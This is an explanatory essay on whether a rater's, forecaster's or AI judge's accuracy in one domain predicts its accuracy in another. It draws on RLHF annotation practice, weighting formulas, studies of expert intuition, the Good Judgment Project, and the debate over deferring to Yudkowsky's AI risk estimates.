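# Carrying a source's track record across domains when weighting raters, AI judges and training data

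## What does it mean to carry a track record from one domain to another?

Carrying a track record from one domain to another means using a source's accuracy on one kind of question to estimate its accuracy on a different kind, where nobody has scored it. A source is anyone or anything whose judgments people use, such as a forecaster, a physician, a paid rater, a website, or an AI model that grades other models. A domain is a set of questions that call on similar knowledge and skill, such as chemistry questions or election forecasts. People often do this informally, as when a newspaper asks a Nobel laureate in physics about the economy. Companies that train AI systems face the problem on a larger scale, because they collect judgments from thousands of people, and from AI models, on nearly every subject users ask about, but have reliable scores for those judges on only a few.

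Suppose a firm that trains a chatbot pays raters to label data or compare the chatbot's answers. It also uses AI judges, which are models that grade, compare or check the outputs of other models. The firm has scored all the raters and judges on coding questions, because it can check code by running tests. Now it needs judgments on medical answers, but it has no medical scores for any of them. Should the rater who did best on coding get the most weight on questions about drug interactions?

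For example, in December 2024 Google told the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic that people rating its Gemini models should no longer skip prompts outside their expertise, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relied on internal guidance seen by TechCrunch. The older guidelines had told anyone without "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to skip the task. The newer ones told raters to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings help measure its systems but don't directly change its algorithms. The subjects can be serious. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* retells a Guardian interview with a Google rater who worked on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer while under pressure to go faster.

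### How ratings train a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and then to imitate good answers people have written. Ratings are usually used after that, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, annotators (raters) rank several of the model's outputs. If more than one annotator has ranked the same outputs, the developers combine the rankings, for example by majority. They then train a reward model, a second model that gives any output a score. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce outputs with higher scores.

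OpenAI's Project Lily is an example of the first step. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes the programme from leaked documents. Hundreds of contractors read real users' prompts, summarize what they think each user wanted, and then rate and critique a set of ChatGPT answers.

Some ratings are labels, which put a single item into a category such as "harmful" or "correct". Others are pairwise preferences, which pick the better of two answers. Developers rely on preferences because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one of their examples, from the public dataset PRISM, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, and another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The rater prefers the Ramaphosa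 answer.

The reward model learns from a large number of such choices by way of the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, a standard formula for paired contests. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, then

P(rater prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The last step trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point, because too much optimization against an imperfect reward model exploits its mistakes without improving the answers. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the preferences without a separate reward model. The basic formula in both methods gives careless and careful choices equal weight.

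AI judges can replace the human raters in the first step, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They can also grade new outputs directly, during training or when a developer tests a finished model, and a reward model is an AI judge in this sense. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that researchers in medicine, psychology and social science were using language models as annotators with no standard procedure for deciding when a model may replace people. On a checkable task, one whose answer somebody can verify without too much time or expense, developers can often do without a judge, because a program can check the sum or run the code. The firm has coding records because code can be checked this way.

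### Why sources get different weights, and why the record is missing

The simplest way to combine several raters is a majority vote. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* that this implicitly treats all raters as equally reliable and their errors as independent. Raters are unlikely to be equally reliable. Some of OpenAI's projects involve more than ten thousand contractors, and Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found several who had been fired for having AI do their work. Another contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

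A weight is the share of influence that a source's judgment gets when someone combines judgments or trains a model on them. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) assigns each comparison a number w between 0 and 1, which it treats as the probability that the label matches the true preference rather than the opposite. A rater who clicks at random has a w of one half and contributes nothing. A saboteur who always picks the worst answer has a w of zero, but is as informative as a perfect rater once the firm knows to flip the label.

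Other methods give each person a single number. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how often each annotator gives the right label for each possible true answer, then averages those rates into one score. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes multiplying each annotator's part of the reward model's training loss by a reliability score. That score is based on how consistently the annotator answers despite changes such as different framing or a different order of options.

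If the firm gives each person a single number, it assumes they are equally reliable on every kind of work. Liu and colleagues call this assumption restrictive, because the same annotator may be highly reliable on some types of prompt and much less reliable on others. How much this matters depends on the work. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how to measure agreement among annotators, concludes that non-experts can label sentiment in text reliably when their labels are pooled, but that legal text often needs lawyers or other experts.

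To score everybody again on medicine, the firm would need gold questions, which are questions with known answers that companies use to screen raters. In medicine the answers have to come from physicians, and physicians disagree. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of AI answers to health questions, includes 29,511 yes-or-no items on whether an answer meets a given criterion, each judged by two to five physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) scored every physician against the others and got 0.672 on macro F1, a measure that averages over both possible verdicts and reaches 1 at full agreement. An AI judge, Gemma-4-31B, got 0.698 against the same physicians. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), using a subset of 52 cases and other AI graders, found the opposite order, with 0.728 among the physicians and 0.667 to 0.674 for the graders. Because physicians disagree this much, the firm would need several of them per question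 before it could call a rater wrong, and a small test could easily rank the wrong judge first.

Statistical methods can estimate reliability without gold answers from who agrees with whom, but they need a good deal of overlapping work from the domain in question. For the classic Dawid–Skene model, Ibrahim and colleagues say the minimum number of labels is proportional to the number of raters times the square of the number of possible answers. Even the test that Calderon and colleagues designed to be inexpensive requires a modest sample annotated by people. On the first day of medical work, the firm has neither the overlapping work nor the annotated sample. It can weight everyone equally, or it can use the coding records, presumably at a discount that depends on how closely skill in the two domains is correlated.

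Carrying a track record to a new domain makes sense only if answers there can be accurate or inaccurate. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, supply evidence about some fact, or hold authority as representatives of the public. A question about dosage calls for evidence, so an annotator's knowledge is a good reason to give their vote more weight. A question about how blunt a chatbot should be with a frightened patient might call for authority, in which case no accuracy score, from this domain or another, is a reason to give one person's vote more weight. Similarly, if the designers wrote the answers to gold questions from their own preferences, a high score on those questions measures conformity with the designers.

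### How to score a source

A track record is a source's scored answers to questions with known answers. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of questions the source got right. When a source states probabilities, the usual choice is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes.

Suppose a rater looks at four programs and puts the chance that each one works at 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The first and third work; the other two fail. With 1 for a program that works and 0 for one that fails, the squared gaps are 0.01, 0.49, 0.16 and 0.04, and their average is 0.175. Lower is better. A perfect source scores 0, and a source that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Most of this rater's penalty comes from the one program that the rater thought would probably work and that failed. (Some forecasting tournaments add the squared gaps for both outcomes,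 "works" and "fails", which doubles every figure.)

Calibration is the match between a source's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a source is well calibrated, events it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Calibration is useful, but it isn't the same as skill. If 60% of all programs work, a rater who gives every program a 60% chance of working is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish good programs from bad ones.

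### Four claims that are easy to run together

Someone who thinks that a good record "carries over" might believe any of the following.

1. Consistency: within one domain, a source that has been accurate stays accurate.
2. Ranking: the sources that did better than others in the old domain also do better in the new one.
3. Level: a source is about as accurate in the new domain as it was in the old one.
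4. Payoff: enough carries over that weights from the old record beat equal weights.

The rest depends on consistency, because a record may be mostly luck. A rater whose true accuracy is 80% has about a one in five chance of getting 18 or more out of 20 questions right, and so appearing to be at least 90% accurate. A rater who lacks a skill in coding can't carry it over to medicine, however similar the two domains are.

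Ranking and level come apart more easily than one might expect. Here are three raters with invented figures, on questions with two possible answers.

| Rater | Accuracy on coding | Accuracy on medicine | Weight from the coding record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 64% | 2.94 |
| B | 85% | 62% | 1.73 |
| C | 75% | 60% | 1.10 |

The sources rank in the same order in both domains, and the cross-domain correlation (the correlation across sources between true accuracy in one domain and true accuracy in the other) is 1, the maximum. But average accuracy falls from 85% on coding to 62% on medicine. If rater A still claims 95% confidence in every medical verdict, A's Brier score rises from about 0.05 on coding to 0.33 on medicine, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time.

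Suppose the firm pools the three votes using the weights in the table, which follow from the Dawid–Skene model. If raters err independently and equally often in both directions, and both answers are equally common, the best weight for a rater with accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)). On coding, A's weight of 2.94 exceeds the 2.83 that B and C have together, so A decides every question and the pooled answer is right 95% of the time, compared with 94.6% for a simple majority vote. With the same weights in medicine, A still decides every question, but the pooled answer is right 64% of the time, compared with 67.7% for a simple majority. Using the coding weights therefore lowers accuracy by almost four percentage points, even though the raters rank in the same order in both domains. If the firm had known the medical accuracies, the same formula would have given weights of 0.58, 0.49 and 0.41, which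 amount to a simple majority vote because any two raters outvote the third.

Studies that measure only one of these things can therefore mislead about the others. *REALM* (2026), a method that estimates annotators' reliability without gold answers, ranked annotators correctly in all fifteen test settings, yet annotators with a true reliability of 0.5 received estimates from 0.33 to 0.82. These errors arose within single datasets, without any change of domain. For AI judges, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) tests whether a correction to a judge's stated confidence, fitted on one task, still works on another. It reports ranking, calibration and the risk in later decisions separately.

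The opposite can also happen. If A stays at 64% on medicine but B is at 58% and C at 52%, the ranking is the same as before and the correlation is still 1. But the majority is now right only 62% of the time, so the firm does better to let A decide. Whether borrowed weights help here depends on how far apart the raters are in medicine, which the firm cannot learn from a coding test.

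## Why might accuracy carry over, and why might it not?

Until the firm has medical scores, it can only ask what made its best coding raters accurate. They may have general habits, such as checking a claim before accepting it and noticing when they don't know something, which would help with drug interactions too. Or they may have learned from ten years of writing code and watching it fail, which would teach them very little about drugs. Most people with a good record probably have some of both.

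### The argument for a general ability to be right

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a bold version of the argument in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009). He suggests that someone who thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center is probably more likely than average to believe in homeopathy, because some people are consistently drawn to contrarian views, though he cites no experiment for this. Other people reject a majority opinion because they studied the question and found the majority's reasons weak. If they usually do this, they should also be right more often than other contrarians on other questions.

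Yudkowsky would look for them by polling ten thousand educated people on a long list of contrarian views, including a few questions he considers settled. On those questions, his answers are atheism, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics (every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of the universe), and disbelief in "p-zombies", imagined beings that are physically identical to people but have no consciousness. If people who gave all three answers were much more likely than other contrarians to think cold fusion is real, Yudkowsky would look into it more, though he wouldn't conclude that it is real. He also suggests asking a thousand economists about many-worlds, to see whether those who accept it make different economic forecasts.

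An anchor is in effect a gold question, and the poll works only if the anchor's answer is right. Some physicists reject many-worlds, so a poll with that anchor might select people who reason well, or only people who reason like Yudkowsky. He also admits that his three anchors have more in common with each other than with, say, dietary science. He could add questions from other fields, such as whether Rorschach ink blots work (he says they don't), but each added question raises the chance that one of the answers is wrong. He treats the whole method as a fallback for when nobody can evaluate the arguments directly.

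The blogger Scott Alexander discusses the idea in *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015). Psychologists infer general intelligence from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Similarly, a general factor of correctness would mean that people who are right about one controversy are right about unrelated ones more often than chance. For example, some people believed that humans had settled the Americas before the Clovis culture when this was a fringe view, and it now looks likely to be true. Alexander suggests, only half joking, that the economists among them may deserve extra trust about the economy.

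He quotes an older essay by Yudkowsky that gives a reason to expect this. A shepherd who can count sheep but not apples probably never understood counting. Similarly, a scientist who weighs evidence carefully in the laboratory but believes nonsense at home may never have understood why the rules of evidence work.

### Four things that could look like general correctness

Alexander gives four reasons why a correlation between accuracy in one field and accuracy in another might mean less than it seems.

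Anyone can score well on a list of controversies by agreeing with the experts. Alexander would leave out people who always do so and score everyone else only on their departures from expert opinion, adding points when they turn out right and subtracting points when they turn out wrong. That makes sense for finding people who can beat the experts, which the firm doesn't need. A rater who looks up what physicians think about a drug and follows their opinion is a good medical rater, even if this takes no special talent.

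The factor might also be intelligence or education. People often object that clever people believe foolish things. Newton was obsessed with alchemy and biblical prophecy, and Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, thought enormous doses of vitamin C would keep everyone healthy. Alexander suspects that these cases are a biased sample, just as everyone can think of a brilliant mathematician who is terrible with language, even though mathematical and verbal skill are correlated in the population. The broader data he found were mixed. Neither intelligence nor education made much difference to belief in climate change, but intelligence had more to do with comfort with nuclear power, and people may hold some of these views to look intelligent. If the factor were intelligence, accuracy would still carry over, but the firm could get the same information from a short aptitude test.

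The correlation could also come entirely from raters who do badly in every domain. Suppose 90 of the firm's 100 raters are attentive. Their accuracies average 80% in both coding and medicine, with a standard deviation of five points in each, and the two are unrelated. The other ten click at random and get 50% on everything. Across all 100 raters, the cross-domain correlation is 0.78. The firm could use the coding record to identify and remove the ten random clickers, but among the remaining 90 the correlation is zero, so weighting their medical ratings by coding accuracy would only add noise.

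Calibration is harder to separate from correctness. If Alice gives the Greek economy a 90% chance of collapse and Bob, with the same information, gives it 80%, one of them seems slightly over- or underconfident. If Bob says 10%, they seem to disagree about Greece. Alexander doesn't know whether the two cases really differ. But calibration is a known skill that people can practise, so a test that asks for probabilities in every field may show only that this skill carries over from one field to another. The firm would get better-calibrated confidence levels from people who have it, but not necessarily better medical verdicts.

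Alexander had a little data on this. He computed a rough calibration score from a survey of readers of LessWrong, the site where Yudkowsky's essay appeared. Better calibration correlated with higher IQ (0.14), belief in global warming (0.13), less support for the "human biodiversity" movement, which stresses inherited differences between human groups (0.10), belief in a near-term global catastrophe (0.08), and support for immigration (0.06). The survey didn't ask for probabilities on immigration or human biodiversity, so skill with probabilities alone can't explain those two correlations.

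These correlations are very weak. The largest accounts for about 2% of the variation between people, and the one for immigration is barely significant (p = 0.048) in a search that tried several questions. Support for immigration is also partly a matter of values, so it is a poor measure of accuracy. Alexander mentioned an unpublished study with a much clearer result, in which poorly calibrated people were more likely to believe in the paranormal. But we would expect this if the correlation came from people who are wrong about everything. He put more hope in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament in which a small group of amateurs kept beating everyone else, though only on international affairs.

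A source can also be right about a few old controversies by luck. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that Aristotle proposed a continent around the South Pole for poor reasons and was right, while the explorer Matthew Flinders dismissed the idea in 1814, after many voyages had found nothing, and was wrong. More questions help only if they are independent. Alexander imagines two rival schools of economics and asks whether it should matter that one did better on nine of ten controversies in archaeology and history. If the schools have equally good judgment and the ten questions are independent, a given school would do better on nine or more only about 1% of the time. But if everyone in a school learned archaeology from the same teacher, they would tend to be right or wrong about everything together, and ten questions might be little better evidence than one.

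### Skill that comes from feedback

The shepherd can move from sheep to apples because counting works on anything, but a lot of expert skill works only in the domain where it was learned. Daniel Kahneman, who had long studied the failures of intuition, and Gary Klein, who had long studied its successes, expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They settled on two conditions for intuitive skill: the environment has to be predictable, and the person needs a chance to learn its regularities. Chess meets both. By one estimate, chess masters recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces. Strong players need about a decade of serious play to learn these patterns, which wouldn't help them predict a drug interaction.

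Some patterns learned in one domain would do harm in another. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in newborn intensive care who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first explain how. Researchers went through particular cases with them to identify the signs they were using, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A nurse with a superb record on adult wards might therefore misread those signs in a newborn, even though both jobs involve spotting infections.

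Even general rules don't always carry over. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky once asked sophisticated statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, to choose sample sizes for realistic experiments. The statisticians chose badly because they followed their intuitions instead of applying rules they certainly knew. This is a problem for the argument about the shepherd, because people can understand counting and still not count.

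Asking the raters how sure they are about medicine wouldn't help much. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were close to worthless, but he still felt just as certain about each new candidate.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about how good experts are because they had studied different domains. Decision researchers had mostly studied fields that deal with behaviour, such as clinical psychology, and found poor judgment, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied static fields, such as physics, and found skill. Experts tend to do well on repetitive tasks with stable materials and good feedback, and badly when they have to predict what people will do. Nurses, physicians and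 auditors appear on both Shanteau's list of good performers and his list of poor ones, presumably because their jobs include both kinds of task. So "medicine" may be too broad to count as one domain, and a good record on reading X-rays might be little evidence of skill at predicting which patients will take their pills.

Accuracy can depend more on the task than on the person. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) compared weather forecasters' predictions of temperature and precipitation, and found much greater differences between the tasks than between the forecasters. So a forecaster's level of accuracy on temperature may not carry over to precipitation, even if the ranking of forecasters does.

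Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* distinguishes expertise, which people acquire from experience and training, from intelligence, which it describes as pure reasoning ability. A coding score reflects both. The firm sees only the total, so it can't tell how much comes from reasoning ability, which should also help with medicine, and how much comes from coding experience, which mostly won't.

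Experts often fail to notice when they have left their field. In a 2019 article, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne used the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgment in another field where they lack the evidence or the skill to evaluate it. One example is the chemist Linus Pauling's views on vitamin C. Such cases show that an excellent record in one field doesn't guarantee accuracy in another. They can't show that experts do worse than other people outside their fields, because nobody collects the cases where experts' opinions outside their fields were sensible.

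### How people carry trust over in practice

Even if some skill carries over, people may be bad at judging how much. *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) tested whether political agreement affects trust on a task that has nothing to do with politics. Participants sorted coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps", and in between they said whether they agreed with political statements. After each answer, they saw the answer of one of four computer programs presented as other participants. Two of the programs agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements, and two agreed on only 20%. In each pair, one program was right about 80% of the shapes and the other about 50%, no better than chance.

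The participants then sorted more shapes, each time choosing which of two sources to consult. They expected a bonus for good performance. Someone with no preference would have chosen each source 25% of the time.

| Source | Times chosen, experiment 1 | Times chosen, experiment 2 | Rated skill at shapes (0–100), experiment 1 | Rated skill at shapes (0–100), experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees on politics, 80% right on shapes | 33% | 33% | 75 | 72 |
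| Agrees on politics, 50% right on shapes | 30% | 27% | 69 | 67 |
| Disagrees on politics, 80% right on shapes | 24% | 23% | 63 | 62 |
| Disagrees on politics, 50% right on shapes | 13% | 18% | 56 | 58 |

Participants did prefer accurate sources, but in the first experiment they more often consulted a political ally who was guessing than an opponent who was right 80% of the time. That result is shaky, since the gap was only just significant (p = 0.038) and the smaller gap in the second experiment wasn't significant (p = 0.11). The ratings are more convincing. In both experiments participants rated the ally who was guessing as significantly better at judging shapes than the accurate opponent. The size of the effect should still be treated with caution, because participants saw each source judge only 20 shapes before rating it. Marks and colleagues also let people continue only if they could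 say which sources were similar to them, which left 97 of 154 in the first experiment and 101 of 186 in the second.

Someone who is sure of their politics sees a source get the political questions "right" and credits it with good judgment in general. To that person, this may feel just like Yudkowsky's method. The method is only as reliable as the answers it uses as anchors, and most people have some answers they consider settled.

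Political agreement can sway people's trust in an expert even when they know the expert's credentials. In May 2026 the UCI School of Social Ecology reported a study in which political agreement with an expert had more than twice the effect of credentials on trust. Participants trusted a mechanical engineer who shared their view on abortion as much as a medical doctor whose views they didn't know. They trusted a doctor with the opposing view no more than an engineer with little relevant experience.

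People can also fail to carry distrust over when they should. The novelist Michael Crichton described a reader who finds a newspaper article on a subject he knows well full of errors, then turns the page and believes the same paper's reporting on foreign affairs. Crichton called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. This is an anecdote, and the reader's trust is partly defensible because different reporters wrote the two articles and the foreign desk may be better. But the same editors probably approved both. A firm that buys ratings from a contractor faces a similar problem, since the contractor's bad record might be due to the whole company or to three people in it.

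### A dispute over one person's record

In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, raised these questions about Yudkowsky himself in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky had begun saying publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel, who put the risk this century in the low-to-mid single digits, in percent, argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

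Garfinkel's case rests mainly on Yudkowsky's earlier predictions. In 1999, at about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology no later than 2010, with human extinction as the default result. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement building an AI that would need little computing power, rewrite its own code and soon take over the world. Garfinkel thought the following decade counted against this picture, because progress had depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. He also thought Yudkowsky had overrated several arguments for AI risk and had never publicly taken account of his failed predictions.

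Nanotechnology and AI are different subjects, but Garfinkel points out that Yudkowsky's predictions about them are very alike. Both times, Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon bring catastrophe. The comparison seems reasonable, because a person's tendency to overconfidence could easily carry over to a new subject even if their knowledge doesn't.

Critics objected that Yudkowsky was barely out of his teens in 1999 and has long since disowned his early work. Garfinkel replied that how people think in their early twenties is likely to predict how they think later. Disowning a failed prediction doesn't remove it from a person's track record, although it should count in their favor if they learned from it.

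A more serious problem is how Garfinkel chose his examples. He calls them "cherry-picked" and says a fuller review would look better for Yudkowsky. After the discussion, he conceded that the post hadn't done enough to support its conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky. Six examples can't measure his accuracy without both his successes and other people's predictions on the same questions. Garfinkel thinks Hanson's side of the 2008 debate has held up better, but Hanson had praised Cyc, an attempt to give a computer common sense by writing down facts by hand. Garfinkel regards Cyc as a clear dead end.

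Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to the method itself. He argued that people who break new ground make big claims, some of which will be badly wrong, and that cautious people have cleaner records partly because they never said anything so ambitious. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but would correct for that and then give his ideas a good deal of weight. Garfinkel answered that an unusually innovative thinker's probabilities don't necessarily deserve unusual weight. He thought that by 2022 his readers already took AI risk seriously and needed a good estimate of its size.

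Whether any of this matters depends on the decision. Ngo considered a research organization whose value depends on a few key claims, and supposed that Yudkowsky is 90% sure of them while everyone else gives them 10%. If a funder halves Yudkowsky's figure for overconfidence and then gives it 30% of the weight, the result is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205. That is about twice what the funder would get by ignoring him, and Ngo thinks a factor of two rarely changes a decision about a grant in so uncertain a field. Another commenter replied that the difference can be far larger. Work to prevent extinction from a pandemic matters only if AI doesn't kill everyone first, so a funder who is 50% sure of doom from AI should halve its value, and one who is 99.99% sure should divide it by 10,000. (The 99.99% was a second-hand report of Yudkowsky's view. Another participant guessed 95%, which would mean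 dividing by 20.)

The commenters even argued about many-worlds, one of Yudkowsky's own anchors. One cited Scott Aaronson, an authority on quantum mechanics who had praised Yudkowsky's essays on the subject but thought them too confident. A former professional physicist replied that Yudkowsky had reached the right conclusions on topics where specialists were confused, and respected him more for it. A third said the essays weren't a track record, because nothing had changed since Yudkowsky wrote them and there was nothing objective to score them against. That seems right, because many-worlds can't serve as a gold question, either for finding good contrarians or for judging Yudkowsky, while physicists still disagree about it.

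## Do the best forecasters stay accurate on new subjects?

Forecasting tournaments are a good way to test whether accuracy lasts, because many people answer the same questions and the outcomes show who was right. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the best-known one from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups competed, and the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Its top forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, beat nearly everyone else year after year. The firm needs to know whether such people would also do well on a subject where nobody has scored them, which is harder to find out.

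### How the tournament worked

IARPA chose the questions, and each group recruited its own forecasters and combined their answers in its own way. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), topics included the price of crude oil, clashes between China and Japan, and leadership changes in Russia and Zimbabwe. Other questions asked whether North Korea would test a nuclear device, whether Moody's would downgrade Greek debt, and whether bird flu would break out in China.

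*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the project. It began with 2,246 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, who were randomly assigned to twelve conditions. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of others' forecasts, some worked in teams, and some traded in a prediction market. Training also differed. Some forecasters spent about 45 minutes learning to reason with probabilities, some learned to think through scenarios, and some had none.

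Forecasters chose which questions to answer, gave probabilities, and could change them until the question closed, about 100 days later on average. The project used a Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), averaged over days and questions. Spreading probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53, and the average forecaster scored 0.30. Forecasters could have improved their scores by choosing easy questions, so the researchers compared each forecaster with others who had answered the same question.

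After the first year, the project picked the five best forecasters from each condition, 60 people in all and roughly the top 2%, and put them in five elite teams of twelve for the second year. It picked new superforecasters the same way after later seasons. The researchers chose the 2% cutoff, so people who just missed it were probably almost as good as those who just made it.

### How much of the record was luck?

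Someone who finishes in the top 2% was probably both skilled and lucky. The skill should last, but there is no reason for the luck to repeat, so we would expect that person to do somewhat worse the next year, an effect called regression to the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between one year's scores and the next is 0.65, the same people should average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in the second year (0.65 × 2.4). If the correlation is 0.4, they should average about 1.

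Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* gives the figure of 0.65 and reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) and AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* both repeat these figures as evidence of skill. They are evidence of some skill, since only 2% of superforecasters would have kept their status by chance.

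But the two figures are hard to reconcile. If scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.65, only about 27% of the top 2% should still be in the top 2% a year later. Keeping 70% there would require a correlation of about 0.95. Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, but the gap is large enough to suggest that something other than their first-year skill helped superforecasters stay on top.

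Other measures of stability are lower. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports that the project's leaderboard rankings correlated at 0.37 between the second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. In the prediction markets, where the score was profit, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.18. Among 515 people who had worked alone, accuracy on a random half of each person's questions correlated at 0.74 with accuracy on the other half.

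The random halves come from the same months, so a forecaster had the same job, free time and interest in the tournament in both. Between seasons these things change, and AI Impacts suggests that some forecasters got tired. Leaderboards also gave people the median score on any question they skipped, which may have blurred the rankings. Still, if a year's gap lowers the correlation this much, the firm should be wary of an old coding record even when the new work is also coding.

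### What the elite teams did

Superforecasters showed no regression to the mean in their second year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports the same for two years running, across hundreds of questions. But the superforecasters had also begun working in teams, which makes people more accurate, so their first-year scores may still have involved luck.

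The second-year scores show roughly how much. They are average Brier scores, on the 0-to-2 scale, for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the time a question was open.

| Group | No probability training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary team | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Superforecasters scored 0.19, and the gap between them and a trained ordinary team was 0.09. Being on an ordinary team improved people's scores by 0.07 or 0.08, so working in elite teams could easily have offset whatever the superforecasters lost when their good luck did not last. Mellers and colleagues thought that top performers learned faster when they worked together.

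*Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* lists finding talented people and putting them in elite teams as two separate reasons for the project's success. But the project did both to the same people at the same time. In Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, Mellers described them as a single intervention, the project's "best, strongest" one. To measure their effects separately, the project could have randomly assigned half of its top performers to work alone.

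A later analysis, which the blog Entropic Thoughts summarizes, broke forecasting errors down into bias, noise (random scatter in people's judgments) and lack of information. Superforecasters improved in the same ways as people in ordinary teams, but by more, and most of the improvement from known methods came from reducing noise. This is mildly encouraging for transfer, because steadier judgment should help on many subjects. But if the steadiness came from teammates who caught each other's mistakes, a superforecaster would lose it when rating chatbot answers alone.

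Evidence about people outside the elite teams is therefore more useful. Mellers, Stone and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), excluded the superforecasters and studied 743 people who took part in both years. They picked out the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, of which people had answered about 15 on average. The two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart on the remaining questions, over nearly two years.

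Even this is partly an effect of teams. Ordinary teams continued into the second year, and team membership had a 0.30 correlation with accuracy, so some of the 100 best probably owed their place to their teammates. That problem doesn't affect the correlation of 0.74 between random halves, because everyone in that sample worked alone. This correlation is the best evidence here that individuals differ in skill, but both halves contained the same mixture of topics, so it can't show what happens when the topic changes.

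### Splitting accuracy by topic

Few analyses have compared the same forecasters' accuracy on different topics. The main one from the Good Judgment Project takes up a single paragraph in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. Mellers and colleagues sorted the questions by region (such as the eurozone, Latin America and China), by the form of the answer, and by how long they stayed open. They scored each forecaster separately in each group. People who did well in one region tended to do well in others, and a single statistical factor accounted for much of the variation.

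This is evidence of transfer, since knowing about the Greek debt crisis doesn't help much with Chinese politics. But the paragraph reports only that the correlations were positive. AI Impacts quotes it to support a stronger claim, that accuracy on some geopolitical questions was "highly correlated" with accuracy on others. The teams are a problem here too, because if a team makes its members more accurate on every region, accuracy will correlate across regions even if no individual has general talent. People who never put in much effort, like the random clickers among the firm's raters, would have a similar effect.

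Moving between regions is also a small change of subject. Looking up how often incumbents survive and then following the news helps a forecaster with both an election in Taiwan and the fate of a prime minister in Iraq. Moving between politics and medicine would be a much harder test.

Tetlock's earlier study of professional experts, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), came closer to testing transfer by comparing experts' forecasts inside and outside their specialties. Atanasov and Himmelstein list 89 correlations between forecasting accuracy and its possible predictors, and only two, both from Tetlock's study, compare accuracy on one subject with accuracy on another. Experts' calibration in their specialty correlated at 0.39 with their calibration outside it. The correlation was 0.31 for discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

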